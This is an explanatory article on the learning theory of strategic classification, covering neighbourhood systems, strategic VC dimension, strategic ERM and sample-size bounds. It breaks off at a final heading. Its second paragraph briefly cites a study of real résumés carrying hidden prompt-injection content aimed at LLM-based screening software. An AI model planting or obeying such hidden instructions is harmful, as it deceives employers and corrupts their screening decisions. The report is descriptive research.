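# Strategic classification: when can a class of classifiers be learned if inputs can move within a neighbourhood?

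## What is strategic classification, and what does "learnable" mean?

Strategic classification is the part of machine-learning theory that studies decision rules that people can react to. A classifier is a rule that gives every input a positive or negative decision, such as granting or refusing a loan, or admitting or rejecting a student. Applicants who know the rule may change what they submit. *Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Mansour and colleagues, 2024) gives the examples of borrowers who take out extra credit cards to raise their credit scores and students who pick easier courses to raise their grade average. Neither change necessarily makes them more likely to repay a loan or finish a degree. Because applicants react to the published rule, the classifier then receives inputs unlike the ones it was accurate on.

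People already adapt to automated screening in this way. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, examined 196,682 real résumés and found that about 1% carried hidden content aimed at the screening software. Milder adjustments seem to be far more common. Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025), in *AI assessment changes human behavior*, found across twelve studies that people present themselves as more analytical when they expect an AI rather than a human to assess them. In one experiment, the same people described their approach to tasks once for each kind of assessor, some days apart. On a seven-point scale of analytical thinking, they averaged 6.00 for the AI and 5.52 for the human. The difference is modest, but with a hypothetical pass mark of 6, 27% of the participants would pass only under AI assessment. That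 figure illustrates how a small shift can change who passes, but it isn't an estimate for real hiring, partly because the participants were mostly online volunteers. They were also guessing what the AI wanted, since nobody had told them that it favoured analytical people.

### The order of play

The theory starts with a simpler case, in which the classifier is public. An agent is the person or system whose input the classifier judges. Each agent has an original input x and a true label y, which is 1 if a positive decision would be correct and 0 otherwise. Each agent also has a neighbourhood N_x, which is the set of inputs, including x itself, that an agent starting at x can present. The interaction then proceeds as follows.

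1. The learner trains a classifier h on unaltered inputs with their true labels, and publishes it.
2. The agent sees h. If h rejects x but accepts some other point of N_x, the agent moves to such a point. Otherwise the agent stays at x.
3. The classifier h decides on the input that the agent now presents.
4. The true label is still y. The learner has made an error if the decision differs from y.

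All agents want the positive decision, whether or not they deserve it. The fourth step limits the model to gaming. A student who becomes a better student by studying harder has changed y, which requires a different model.

Suppose that borrowers with a credit score of 620 or more repay and all others default, and that anyone can add up to 20 points to their score without becoming a better borrower. A bank that publishes a cut-off of 620 will lend to everybody who started at 600 or above, and will lose money on those who started between 600 and 619. If it publishes 640 instead, an applicant at 620 can reach 640 and get the loan, while an applicant at 619 can only reach 639. The bank then makes no errors, but creditworthy applicants who started between 620 and 639 have to inflate their scores to get a loan.

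### Where the model comes from

This set-up draws on two lines of work. One is represented by Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012). *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* models spam filtering as a game between an email provider and senders. The provider chooses a filter at the same time as the senders choose how to alter their messages, and neither side sees the other's choice. Earlier models had usually assumed that one side's gain is the other's loss, but the paper drops this assumption because a fraudster's profit is not simply the reverse of a provider's filtering accuracy. It derives conditions under which the game has exactly one Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither side can gain by changing its own choice alone.

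The order of play set out above is sequential rather than simultaneous, which makes the game a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits first and a follower responds. Brückner and Scheffer had already treated spam filtering this way in 2011, with the learner as leader, in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*. The 2012 paper says it is usually pessimistic to assume that spammers know the filter, since email providers do not disclose their filters in full.

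*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gave the field its usual form. A leader, "Jury", publishes a classifier, and a follower, "Contestant", may alter an input x at a cost. Jury succeeds when the decision matches the true label of the original input. The paper's opening example is school admission. The number of books in a household predicts how well a child does at school, but parents who know that a school counts books can buy some and leave them unread. Acceptance is worth 1 to Contestant and rejection −1, so Contestant gains 2 by moving from rejection to acceptance, and does so only if the move costs less than 2. The costs therefore matter only because they determine which inputs Contestant can reach from x for less than 2. The set of those inputs is the neighbourhood N_x.

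Hardt and colleagues found efficient learning algorithms for "separable" costs, where the cost of a move is a value attached to the destination minus a value attached to the starting point, or zero if the difference is negative. The price of extra books has this form. For general costs, they proved that even closely approximating the best classifier is NP-hard, so no fast algorithm exists unless P = NP. The obstacle is computing time, so it remains even if the Jury knows the whole population and every true label. The number of examples a learner needs is a separate question, because unlimited computing time can't make up for having too few.

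*On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that the game between Jury and Contestant is still the common formulation. Its most demanding assumption, which *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) singles out, is probably that agents know the classifier exactly. The participants in Goergen and colleagues' study clearly did not have this knowledge.

### What it means to learn a class

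To ask whether agents' moves make learning harder, we first need a definition of learning without moves. The standard one is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) traces to Vapnik and Chervonenkis in 1974 and to Valiant in 1984. The learner has a base class H, a set of classifiers used as the benchmark. For the bank, H might be all possible cut-offs on the credit score. The learner receives m pairs, each an input and its true label, drawn independently from an unknown probability distribution D. It returns a classifier, whose error is the probability that it mislabels the input in a new pair drawn from D.

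The class H is PAC learnable if there is a learner that meets the following condition for every error margin ε > 0 and failure probability δ > 0. There must be a sample size m such that, for every distribution D, the learner's error exceeds that of the best classifier in H by at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. With ε = δ = 0.05, for example, the learner must have at least a 95% chance of producing a classifier whose error is within five percentage points of the best. The size m may depend on H, ε and δ, but not on D, which the learner does not know.

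In the realizable case, some classifier in H makes no errors, as when every borrower with a score of 620 or more repays and nobody else does. The agnostic case doesn't assume this. Some borrowers with a score of 700 may default, and some with 580 may repay. If the best cut-off errs on 8% of borrowers, the learner has to find a classifier with an error rate of at most 8% plus ε.

The obvious method is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which chooses from H a classifier with the fewest errors on the sample. If borrowers with scores of 560 and 605 defaulted and borrowers with scores of 631 and 690 repaid, every cut-off above 605 and up to 631 fits the sample perfectly, and an ERM learner may return any of them.

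### Shattering and the VC dimension

Whether ERM is reliable depends on how freely H can label points. A class shatters a set of points if it can produce every possible labelling of them. The cut-offs shatter any single score, since one cut-off accepts it and another rejects it, but they shatter no pair, because no cut-off accepts the lower score and rejects the higher. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, written d, is the size of the largest set that the class shatters, so cut-offs have d = 1. Intervals, which accept every score between two limits, have d = 2, because they can label two points in all four ways but cannot accept the outer two of three points and reject the middle one. The class of all classifiers that accept only finitely many real numbers shatters every finite set of points, so its VC dimension is infinite.

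A class H with infinite VC dimension cannot be learned. For any sample size m, H shatters some set of 2m points. Let D be uniform over these points, and choose their labels by coin flips. Some classifier in H matches the labels perfectly, so the case is realizable. But the learner sees at most half of the points in a sample of m examples, and the labels it sees carry no information about the rest. It errs on half of the unseen points on average, so its expected error is at least 1/4. Since this holds for every m, no sample size can guarantee a smaller expected error.

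A finite VC dimension makes learning possible because it limits the growth function Π(m), the largest number of labellings that the class produces on m points. Cut-offs produce m + 1 labellings, one for each place where the cut can fall. Intervals produce m(m + 1)/2 + 1, which is 56 for ten points, out of 1,024 possible labellings. By the Sauer–Shelah–Perles bound, any class with finite VC dimension d satisfies Π(m) ≤ (em/d)^d for every m ≥ d, where e ≈ 2.718. For intervals and ten points, the bound is about 185. The growth function is therefore either 2^m for every m or at most a polynomial in m.

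This matters because a bad classifier is unlikely to fit a large sample perfectly. In the realizable case, a classifier with error above ε gets all m examples right with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which shrinks exponentially as m grows. If H is finite, multiplying this bound by the number of classifiers in H bounds the probability that any bad one fits the sample. For an infinite H, the proof compares the sample with a second, imaginary sample of the same size, and uses the growth function on the 2m points instead of the number of classifiers. A polynomial times an exponentially shrinking quantity goes to zero, so for large m every classifier that fits the sample probably has error at most ε.

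### How many examples

Arguments of this type, worked out in detail, give the standard sample sizes. *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability* (Filmus, Moran and colleagues, 2026) states them in the form below. The last column sets every constant factor to 1 and uses natural logarithms.

| Case and learner | Order of the sample size | For d = 10, ε = δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Realizable, best possible learner | (d + log(1/δ))/ε | 260 |
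| Realizable, ERM | (d log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε | 660 |
| Agnostic, best possible learner and ERM | (d + log(1/δ))/ε² | 5,200 |

In the realizable case, a single mistake on the sample rules out a classifier, and a classifier with error ε makes its first mistake after about 1/ε examples. In the agnostic case, even the best classifier makes mistakes, so the learner has to compare error rates that may differ by only ε. That takes on the order of 1/ε² examples, as does telling apart two coins whose chances of heads differ by ε. Ben-David and colleagues recount that the 1/ε² rate remains even when every input has one fixed correct label, provided that classifiers in H can disagree on arbitrarily many inputs, as cut-offs on the real line can.

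For some classes, ERM cannot avoid the extra factor log(1/ε). Whether another learner could always avoid it was an open question for decades. Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, proved that a majority vote of ERM classifiers trained on carefully overlapping parts of the sample always avoids it. Larsen (2022), in *Bagging is an Optimal PAC Learner*, then showed that bagging, a much older and simpler voting method that trains its classifiers on random subsamples, does equally well up to a constant factor.

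These formulas describe how the number of examples needed grows, but they omit constants that can be large. At the values in the table, a classic bound that Hanneke restates with its constants guarantees the result for realizable ERM with about 4,750 examples. Hanneke's own proof for the voting method requires about 572,000. At least with that proof's constants, the voting method's better formula would give a lower number only at error margins far smaller than anyone would ask for.

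A finer bound uses the growth function directly. If Π(m) is at most C·m^k for some constant C, Filmus and colleagues show that realizable ERM needs on the order of (k log(k/ε) + log C + log(1/δ))/ε examples. For small ε, the exponent k takes the place of d in the bound, and for some classes k is much smaller than d.

All of this assumes that inputs stay where they are. Once agents move, a published classifier h labels the original inputs as some other classifier would. The learner is in effect choosing from the class of these other classifiers, which has its own VC dimension. In the bank example, the VC dimension is still 1, because a published cut-off of 640 acts on the original scores as a cut-off of 620, and every other cut-off also drops by 20 points. Cohen and colleagues ask about the general case: "Does learnability imply strategic learnability?" It does for cut-offs, but not for some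 other classes whose VC dimension is also 1, even when the moves are simple. This contradicts the natural guess, as Filmus and colleagues describe it, that simple moves preserve learnability because small changes to inputs should do little statistical damage.

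## How do a base class and a neighbourhood system form the strategic class?

The bank's published cut-off of 640 acts as a cut-off of 620 on the original scores, and the same kind of translation works for any classifier h, as long as every input x has a known neighbourhood N_x. The rule that assigns these neighbourhoods is the neighbourhood system N. In the notation of Filmus and colleagues, the strategic classifier h^N labels original inputs as follows:

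h^N(x) = 1 exactly when some x′ in N_x has h(x′) = 1.

The strategic class H^N is the set of all classifiers h^N with h in the base class H.

In the bank example, N_x contains every score from x to x + 20. Suppose the bank offers a product for borrowers with mid-range scores and accepts only scores from 640 to 660. The strategic classifier then accepts original scores from 620 to 660. The lower limit drops by 20 because applicants can raise their scores by up to 20 points, and the upper limit stays at 660 because they can't lower them.

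These neighbourhoods are uniform, since every applicant can gain the same 20 points, but the definition also allows neighbourhoods that depend on the input. Filmus and colleagues give an example in the plane, where an agent's second coordinate measures its resources and determines how far it can move. Agents with a negative second coordinate can't move at all.

An agent can normally leave its input unchanged, so N_x contains x by default. This could fail if, for instance, an application form no longer lists a qualification that some applicants hold, and they must enter something else. Then h might accept x while h^N rejects it. Filmus and colleagues note that their results don't require N_x to contain x.

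### From costs to neighbourhoods

Many papers specify the cost of moving instead of listing the possible moves. Suppose a positive decision is worth r > 0 to an agent and a negative one is worth nothing. Moving from x to z costs c(x, z), with c(x, x) = 0. An agent at x who presents z then has utility r·h(z) − c(x, z). *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (Sundaram, Vullikanti and colleagues, 2021) uses this utility.

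If h accepts x, the agent already has r for free and cannot do better. If h rejects x, moving to another rejected point brings no gain and may cost something. Moving to an accepted point z brings r − c(x, z), which is at least zero exactly when the cost is no more than r. The points worth considering are therefore

N_x = {z : c(x, z) ≤ r}.

If a loan is worth 400 dollars to an applicant and each extra point on the credit score costs 20 dollars, the applicant can add up to 20 points before the cost exceeds the loan's value. If the loan is worth 800 dollars and each point costs 40 dollars, the neighbourhood is the same, and so are the decisions. Zhang and Conitzer (2021) therefore remark in *Incentive-Aware PAC Learning* that a model with two labels can omit costs and keep only the list of feasible moves.

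When the cost is exactly r, the agent is indifferent, and papers differ on whether it moves. Hardt and colleagues assume that it stays put, so their model uses a strict inequality. *Strategic Classification with Non-Linear Classifiers* (Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld, 2025) includes the boundary. With a published cut-off of 640, an applicant who starts at exactly 620 gets the loan only under the second convention. Credit scores are whole numbers, so this could affect a noticeable share of applicants. Both conventions yield a neighbourhood system, and the results below hold under either.

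Any neighbourhood system can also be expressed through costs, by making a move from x cost zero if the destination lies in N_x and infinity otherwise. Agents with these costs can usefully reach exactly the points of N_x, whatever the value of r. Costs therefore describe the same situations as neighbourhoods, provided that agents who start at the same x have the same gain and costs. If some applicants at 610 need the loan more urgently than others, their urgency must be part of the input. Sundaram and colleagues do this in their proofs by treating the pair (x, r) as the input.

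A neighbourhood system is also a directed graph, with an arrow from x to every point of N_x. According to Cohen and colleagues, Zhang and Conitzer introduced this manipulation graph. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026), for example, still uses it. The table shows how the main notations correspond.

| Paper | An agent at x can present z if | Input after the move | Strategic classifier | Strategic class |
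|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardt and colleagues | c(x, z) < 2 | Δ(x) | accepts the set Γ(h) | no symbol |
| Zhang and Conitzer | x → z | no symbol | ĥ | Ĥ |
| Sundaram and colleagues | c(z; x) ≤ r | Δ_c(x, r; h) | κ_c(h) | H̃ |
| Cohen and colleagues | z is in N_G[x] | π_{G,h}(x) | h̄_G | H̄_G |
| Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld | c(x, z) ≤ α | Δ_h(x) | h_Δ | H_Δ |
| Filmus and colleagues | z is in N_x | no symbol | h^N | H^N |

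Sundaram and colleagues write the destination before the starting point. Cohen and colleagues use square brackets for the neighbourhood that includes x and round brackets for the one that excludes it.

### Strategic loss as ordinary loss

Let π(x) be the input that an agent starting at x presents after seeing h. The agent receives the decision h(π(x)), which always equals h^N(x). We check this in three cases.

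- If h accepts x, the agent stays and h accepts it. Since x lies in N_x, h^N(x) is also 1.
- If h rejects x but accepts some other point of N_x, the agent moves to such a point and h accepts it there. The same point makes h^N(x) equal to 1.
- If h rejects every point of N_x, the agent stays and h rejects it. By definition, h^N(x) is 0.

The strategic loss of h is the probability that the decision after movement differs from the true label y. Gaming leaves y unchanged, so

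Pr[h(π(x)) ≠ y] = Pr[h^N(x) ≠ y].

The right-hand side is the ordinary error of h^N on unmoved inputs. On the left-hand side, the inputs that reach the classifier depend on the classifier itself. In the bank example, scores pile up at whichever cutoff the bank publishes, whether 640 or 700. On the right-hand side, inputs come from the same distribution D whatever the classifier. Ordinary learning theory assumes a fixed distribution, so it applies directly to the right-hand side.

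The equation also removes the need to predict where agents will move. An applicant at 630 might present 640, 645 or 650, and the bank would make the same decision in each case. Cohen and colleagues therefore let agents choose freely among accepted points.

Some papers measure the complexity of a class through its losses, using the patterns of right and wrong decisions its classifiers can produce. *Learning Losses for Strategic Classification* (2022) notes that this gives the same VC dimension as counting labellings for the ordinary 0–1 loss, then turns to a different loss for which the two dimensions can differ. With the loss defined above, the strategic VC dimension is the VC dimension of H^N.

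### If the strategic VC dimension is finite

The learner can use ERM with h^N in place of h. Zhang and Conitzer call this method incentive-aware ERM, and Sundaram and colleagues call it strategic ERM. It has three steps.

1. Collect a sample of unmoved inputs x_1, …, x_m with their true labels, and find the neighbourhood of each input.
2. For each h in H, count the examples on which h^N(x_i) differs from y_i.
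3. Publish a classifier h with the lowest count.

This is ordinary ERM over the class H^N, except that the learner publishes h itself at the end. If H^N has finite VC dimension, the standard ERM guarantee applies, with the sample sizes given earlier. By the equation above, the strategic loss of h is then within ε of the lowest strategic loss in H, with probability at least 1 − δ. If several classifiers in H have the same strategic version, the learner can publish any of them.

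The number of examples needed depends on the VC dimension of H^N, which may differ from that of H. With the same ε, δ and constants as before, the agnostic formula gives about 1,600 examples for a class of VC dimension 1 when inputs cannot move. If its strategic class has VC dimension 10, the number rises to 5,200.

Zhang and Conitzer use a small example to show how ordinary ERM can fail. Of three inputs, a, b and c, an agent at a can move to b and an agent at b can move to c, but an agent at a cannot reach c. Half the population starts at a and should be rejected, and the other half starts at b and should be accepted. H contains all eight possible classifiers. Ordinary ERM picks one that rejects a and accepts b, since this fits the data perfectly. Once the learner publishes it, everyone at a moves to b, and half of all decisions are wrong. More data would not help, because the classifier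 already fits the unmoved population without error.

Strategic ERM instead looks for a classifier whose strategic version rejects a and accepts b. Only the classifier that accepts c alone does this. Agents at b move to c and are accepted, agents at a cannot reach c, and every decision is correct.

### The learner has to publish h

In this example, the strategic version of "accept only c" is "accept b and c", which describes exactly who gets in when "accept only c" is published. If "accept b and c" were published instead, agents at a would move to b and get in too. Likewise, a bank that replaced its published cut-off of 640 with the effective cut-off of 620 would again lend to everyone from 600 upwards.

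Publishing h^N applies the map a second time. The resulting classifier, (h^N)^N, accepts everyone who can reach an accepted point of h in at most two moves. If the moves are transitive, meaning that x can reach w directly whenever x can reach z and z can reach w, then (h^N)^N = h^N, and no agent gains anything by moving after the learner publishes h^N.

*Classification with Strategically Withheld Data* (2020) studies a transitive case, in which applicants can leave out parts of their data. Leaving out one item and then another has the same result as leaving out both at once. Zhang and Conitzer prove that transitivity is necessary as well as sufficient. Suppose x can reach z and z can reach w, but x cannot reach w, and let h accept only w. Then h^N accepts z and rejects x, so an agent at x would gain by moving to z if the learner published h^N. Moves of limited length are usually not transitive.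 If the limit is 20 points, for example, two moves can cover 40.

### If the strategic VC dimension is infinite

A finite VC dimension of H^N is therefore enough for strategic learning. It is also necessary, even for improper learners, which may publish a classifier from outside H.

Suppose a learner L solves the strategic problem. For any distribution D, it takes m unmoved examples and, with probability at least 1 − δ, returns a classifier g whose strategic loss is at most ε above the lowest in H. Running L on the same sample and returning g^N instead of g gives an ordinary learner for H^N. The ordinary error of g^N equals the strategic loss of g, and the lowest ordinary error in H^N equals the lowest strategic loss in H. So, with probability at least 1 − δ, the ordinary error of g^N is at most ε above the lowest in H^N. If g lies outside H, g^N may lie outside H^N, but ordinary PAC learning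 allows that.

If H^N has infinite VC dimension, no such ordinary learner exists, so L cannot exist. The coin-flip argument for ordinary learning also applies here, using inputs that H^N shatters. For every sample size, there is a distribution on which some h in H has no strategic loss but the learner's expected strategic loss is at least 1/4.

The translation also preserves the number of examples needed for learning. Zhang and Conitzer conclude that, in the agnostic case, no other method can need fewer examples than strategic ERM by more than a constant factor.

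When the neighbourhoods are known, a learner learns nothing new by publishing trial classifiers and watching how agents respond. Cohen and colleagues point out that a learner that knows x and its possible moves can work out the moved input without observing it, at least if it also knows how agents choose among accepted points. An ordinary learner could therefore simulate the experiment on a sample of unmoved data, so the impossibility result also covers learners that experiment.

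H is thus strategically learnable exactly when H^N has finite VC dimension. Sometimes it is enough that H has finite VC dimension. Cohen and colleagues prove, for example, that H^N then has finite VC dimension too if there is a common limit on the number of moves from each input.

### What the equivalence assumes

The argument relies on three assumptions about what the learner knows and what agents want.

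The learner has to know at least some of the neighbourhoods. Cohen and colleagues observe that strategic ERM uses only those of the inputs in the sample. A bank would still need to know how far each past applicant could have raised their score, which seems a lot to ask. The impossibility result doesn't depend on this assumption, since a learner that fails even with full knowledge of the neighbourhoods would also fail with less.

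The training data also has to consist of unmoved inputs. Zhang and Conitzer justify this by considering data from people who had no interest in influencing the learning process. Records of past loan applications often won't qualify, because those applicants were trying to satisfy an earlier rule. Cohen and colleagues suggest publishing a classifier that accepts everybody during the training phase, so that nobody has a reason to move and the learner sees the original inputs. This works in theory, but a bank would have to lend to every applicant until it had collected enough data.

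Finally, all agents must want the positive label. Sundaram and colleagues mention the early rules for COVID-19 testing as a counterexample, because some people with low incomes and no paid leave preferred not to be tested. An agent who wants a negative decision gets a positive one only if h accepts every point the agent can reach. For that agent, the definition of h^N would need "every" in place of "some", so a population with mixed aims needs a different strategic class.

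### Unions, intersections and complements

The map from h to h^N has simple algebraic properties, which are easiest to state for sets. If A is the set of inputs that h accepts, then h^N accepts the set A^N of all inputs from which an agent can reach A.

The map from A to A^N preserves inclusion. If B contains A, then anyone who can reach A can reach B, so B^N contains A^N. Therefore, anyone who could get accepted under a published rule can still get accepted if the rule is made more lenient.

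The map also commutes with unions: (A ∪ B)^N = A^N ∪ B^N, because an agent can reach A ∪ B exactly when it can reach a point of A or a point of B. The same holds for infinite unions, so A^N is the union, over all points z in A, of the sets of agents who can reach z. We can therefore work out the strategic version of every classifier if we know which agents can reach each point.

For intersections, however, (A ∩ B)^N lies inside A^N ∩ B^N and may be smaller. Suppose agents on the number line can move by up to 1 in either direction, and let A = {0} and B = {2}. Then A^N = [−1, 1] and B^N = [1, 3], which share only the point 1. An agent at 1 can move to satisfy either rule, but not both at once, because A ∩ B is empty. So (A ∩ B)^N is empty too, while A^N ∩ B^N = {1}.

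The strategic version of a complement also need not be the complement of the strategic version. With the same moves, let A be the set of all numbers from 6 upwards. Its strategic version accepts everything from 5 upwards, so the complement of that version is the numbers below 5. The complement of A is the numbers below 6, and its strategic version accepts everything below 7. Agents from 5 up to, but not including, 7 can be accepted under either rule.

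In ordinary learning, swapping the two labels does not change the VC dimension, because a class can produce all labellings of a set exactly when the class of its complements can. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld point out that this symmetry fails once agents move, since they always move towards acceptance. For example, let each classifier in H accept a single real number, and let each classifier in a second class reject a single real number. Both classes have VC dimension 1. If agents can move by up to 1, the strategic class of H consists of all intervals of length 2. These shatter the points 0 and 1, but intervals cannot shatter three points, so the strategic VC dimension is 2. In the second class, every agent can step away from the one rejected number, so every strategic classifier accepts everybody and the strategic VC dimension is 0.

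This also shows that different classifiers can have the same strategic version. Some classifiers, however, aren't the strategic version of any classifier. With moves of up to 1 on the line, a published rule that accepts a number z lets in all agents who start from z − 1 to z + 1, so no rule can let in exactly the agents who start between 0 and 1. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld show that such classifiers also exist in higher dimensions, and derive geometric conditions that rule out certain classifiers.

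For a target set of agents G, let A be the set of points that only agents in G can reach. Some published rule lets in exactly the agents in G if and only if the rule that accepts A does. By construction, A^N, the set of agents this rule lets in, contains nobody outside G. Any other rule that lets in exactly G can accept only points of A, because every other point can be reached by somebody outside G. Accepting more points never shuts anyone out, so if such a rule exists, A^N contains all of G. For G = [0, 3] and moves of up to 1, A = [1, 2], and accepting it lets in exactly the agents from 0 to 3. For G = [0, 1], A is empty and accepting it lets in nobody, so no rule lets in exactly G.

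### Thresholds when some agents can move and others cannot

A threshold accepts every number from some value t upwards, so any two thresholds are nested. Because the map preserves inclusion, the sets it produces from them are nested too. If all agents can move up by the same amount, as in the bank example, each of these sets is another threshold. If the available moves depend on the input, the sets can have other shapes.

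An exam has a pass mark of 6. Only students who scored below 5 may hand in extra work, which is worth up to 2 marks but doesn't measure how well they know the subject. A student with 4.5 can reach 6 and pass, but a student with 5.5 fails because they aren't eligible for the extra work. The students who can pass are those with original marks in [4, 5) or [6, ∞). This set has a gap, so the strategic classifier is not a threshold. Other pass marks produce the following sets.

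| Published pass mark | Original marks that pass |
|---|---|
| 5 | [3, ∞) |
| 5.5 | [3.5, 5) and [5.5, ∞) |
| 6 | [4, 5) and [6, ∞) |
| 6.5 | [4.5, 5) and [6.5, ∞) |
| 7 | [7, ∞) |

Each set in the table contains all the sets below it. Thresholds are nested, meaning that of any two, one contains the other. The map preserves inclusion, so their strategic versions are nested too. A nested class cannot shatter two points p and q, because it would need one set that contains p but not q and another that contains q but not p, and neither would contain the other. The strategic class of thresholds therefore has VC dimension at most 1. This holds for every neighbourhood system, because the proof assumes nothing about the moves. The dimension can be 0, for instance if everyone can move anywhere and every threshold accepts the whole population.

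Learning the best pass mark is therefore no harder than learning an ordinary threshold, but the best pass mark may still be poor. Suppose that original marks are spread evenly from 0 to 10 and that exactly the students at 6 or above deserve to pass. A pass mark of 6 would make no errors if students did no extra work. When they can do extra work, a pass mark of 6 wrongly passes everyone whose original mark is in [4, 5), and a pass mark of 7 wrongly fails everyone in [6, 7). A pass mark t between 6 and 7 wrongly passes 7 − t marks' worth of students and wrongly fails t − 6 marks' worth, which is 1 mark's worth in total, or 10% of students. Lower and higher pass marks do worse, so extra work raises the lowest possible error rate from 0 to 10%. PAC learnability guarantees only an error rate close to this minimum.

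Nesting can also come from the allowed moves instead of the base class. Under the separable costs of Hardt and colleagues, moving from x to z costs c₂(z) − c₁(x), or zero if that difference is negative. Whether an agent can gain acceptance therefore depends only on c₁(x) and the lowest c₂(z) among accepted points. Hardt and colleagues show that every classifier ends up accepting exactly those agents whose c₁(x) exceeds some threshold. These sets are nested, and Sundaram and colleagues note that the strategic VC dimension is 1 under separable costs when all agents value acceptance equally.

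Because the thresholds are nested, their VC dimension does not rise when inputs can move. A VC dimension of 1 would not be enough to guarantee this. For example, the classifiers that each accept a single real number also have VC dimension 1, but they are not nested, and letting inputs move by up to 1 raises their dimension to 2.

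## How many more examples are needed when each input has finitely many moves?

Letting inputs move can raise the VC dimension, and a higher VC dimension means the learner needs more examples. Cohen and colleagues bounded this increase when the learner knows the manipulation graph and every input has at most k outgoing arrows, not counting the option of staying put. If the base class H has VC dimension d, the strategic class H^N has VC dimension at most on the order of d log(kd) for any such graph. For every d and k, they also constructed a class and a graph for which it is at least d log₂ k. Every learnable class is therefore also strategically learnable when the number of moves has a common limit, and for a fixed d, the number of examples needed grows at most logarithmically with k.

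### Why the increase is at most logarithmic

The upper bound follows from counting the labellings that H^N can produce on m inputs.

1. List the m inputs together with every point that agents starting there can reach. Each input adds itself and at most k other points, so the list has at most (k + 1)m points.
2. Whether h^N accepts an input depends only on how h labels the neighbourhood of that input. If two classifiers agree on the whole list, their strategic versions therefore agree on all m inputs.
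3. It follows that H^N produces at most as many labellings on the m inputs as H produces on (k + 1)m points. By the Sauer–Shelah–Perles bound, that is at most (e(k + 1)m/d)^d.
4. If H^N shatters the m inputs, it produces all 2^m labellings of them. Then 2^m ≤ (e(k + 1)m/d)^d.

The left-hand side doubles with each additional input, while the right-hand side grows only polynomially, so the inequality fails once m is large enough. For d = 1 and k = 4, the right-hand side is about 13.6m, so the inequality holds for m = 6 (64 < 82) but fails for m = 7 (128 > 95). A class of VC dimension 1 therefore has a strategic VC dimension of at most 6 if no input has more than four moves.

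In general, taking logarithms of the inequality gives m ≤ d log(e(k + 1)m/d). By a lemma of Filmus and colleagues, this implies m ≤ 4d log(e(k + 1)), which for k ≥ 2 matches the lower bound of d log k up to a constant factor. Cohen and colleagues get a slightly weaker bound, d log(kd), because they use a rougher count, of order (km)^d, which omits the division by d.

### A class that needs the logarithm

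The lower bound comes from a graph with a few hubs, inputs that can move, surrounded by points that cannot. For d = 1 and k = 4 there are two hubs, A and B. An agent at A can move to a₁, a₂, a₃ or a₄, and an agent at B can move to b₁, b₂, b₃ or b₄. The base class has four classifiers, each with a different two-bit code. Classifier h_j accepts a_j if the first bit of its code is 1, accepts b_j if the second bit is 1, and rejects everything else, including both hubs.

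| Classifier | Code | Points it accepts | Decision for agents from A | Decision for agents from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 01 | b₁ | reject | accept |
| h₂ | 10 | a₂ | accept | reject |
| h₃ | 11 | a₃ and b₃ | accept | accept |
| h₄ | 00 | none | reject | reject |

The base class has VC dimension 1. It shatters the single point b₁, which h₁ accepts and h₄ rejects. To shatter two points, it would need a classifier that accepts both. Only h₃ accepts two points, a₃ and b₃, and no classifier accepts just one of them, so the class cannot shatter any pair.

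The last two columns contain all four possible labellings of the hubs, so the strategic class shatters A and B. Before agents move, the classifiers differ at various points, and no two points are enough to distinguish them all. Movement combines these differences at the hubs, because an agent at A is accepted if the classifier accepts any of the four points around it.

With more neighbours, the codes can be longer. If k is a power of 2, Cohen and colleagues use log k hubs with k neighbours each, and k classifiers whose codes have log k bits. For k = 1,024, ten hubs raise the VC dimension from 1 to 10. For larger d, they take d separate copies of the graph and let each classifier behave independently on each copy. For example, three copies of the two-hub graph give a base class of VC dimension 3 and a strategic class of VC dimension 6.

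### From dimensions to sample sizes

Putting the upper bound into the standard formulas gives the number of examples that strategic ERM needs. Cohen and colleagues obtain a sample size of order (d log(kd) + log(1/δ))/ε² in the agnostic case and (d log(kd) log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε in the realizable case. Their lower bounds have log k in place of log(kd), and the realizable one lacks the factor log(1/ε). These lower bounds hold for every learning algorithm, so none can avoid the dependence on k.

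The table shows the growth for d = 10. The dimensions in the second column come from the hub construction, and those in the third from solving the inequality in step 4 directly. The sample sizes come from the agnostic formula with ε = δ = 0.05 and all constant factors set to 1, as before. When inputs cannot move, that formula gives 5,200 examples.

| Moves per input, k | Strategic VC dimension in the hub example | Highest possible strategic VC dimension, by the inequality | Sample sizes for these two dimensions |
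|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 78 | 13,200 and 32,400 |
| 100 | 60 | 116 | 25,200 and 47,600 |
| 1,000 | 90 | 153 | 37,200 and 62,400 |

In the last column, each tenfold increase in the number of moves adds 12,000 to 15,000 examples, so going from 10 moves to 1,000 less than doubles the upper figure. Going from no moves to 10 can increase the number of examples by a larger factor, since even the hub example then needs about two and a half times as many. These figures are for the worst case. Cut-offs, for instance, keep a VC dimension of at most 1 however many moves there are.

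The logarithm matters most when moves are combinations of smaller changes. Suppose a loan applicant can falsify any combination of the 20 yes/no answers on a form. Then k is about a million, but log k is only 20. The bound on the strategic VC dimension is therefore of order 20d, and it grows in proportion to the number of answers.

Strategic ERM uses only the neighbourhoods of the sampled inputs, so 1,000 examples with at most ten moves each involve at most 11,000 points, even if the graph is infinite. The guarantee still covers future agents whose neighbourhoods the learner has never seen, because they come from the same distribution as the sample and the VC bound applies to H^N as a whole. The learner can run ERM without knowing k, but it needs an upper bound on k to work out how many examples are enough.

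### Why an adversary is easier to learn against

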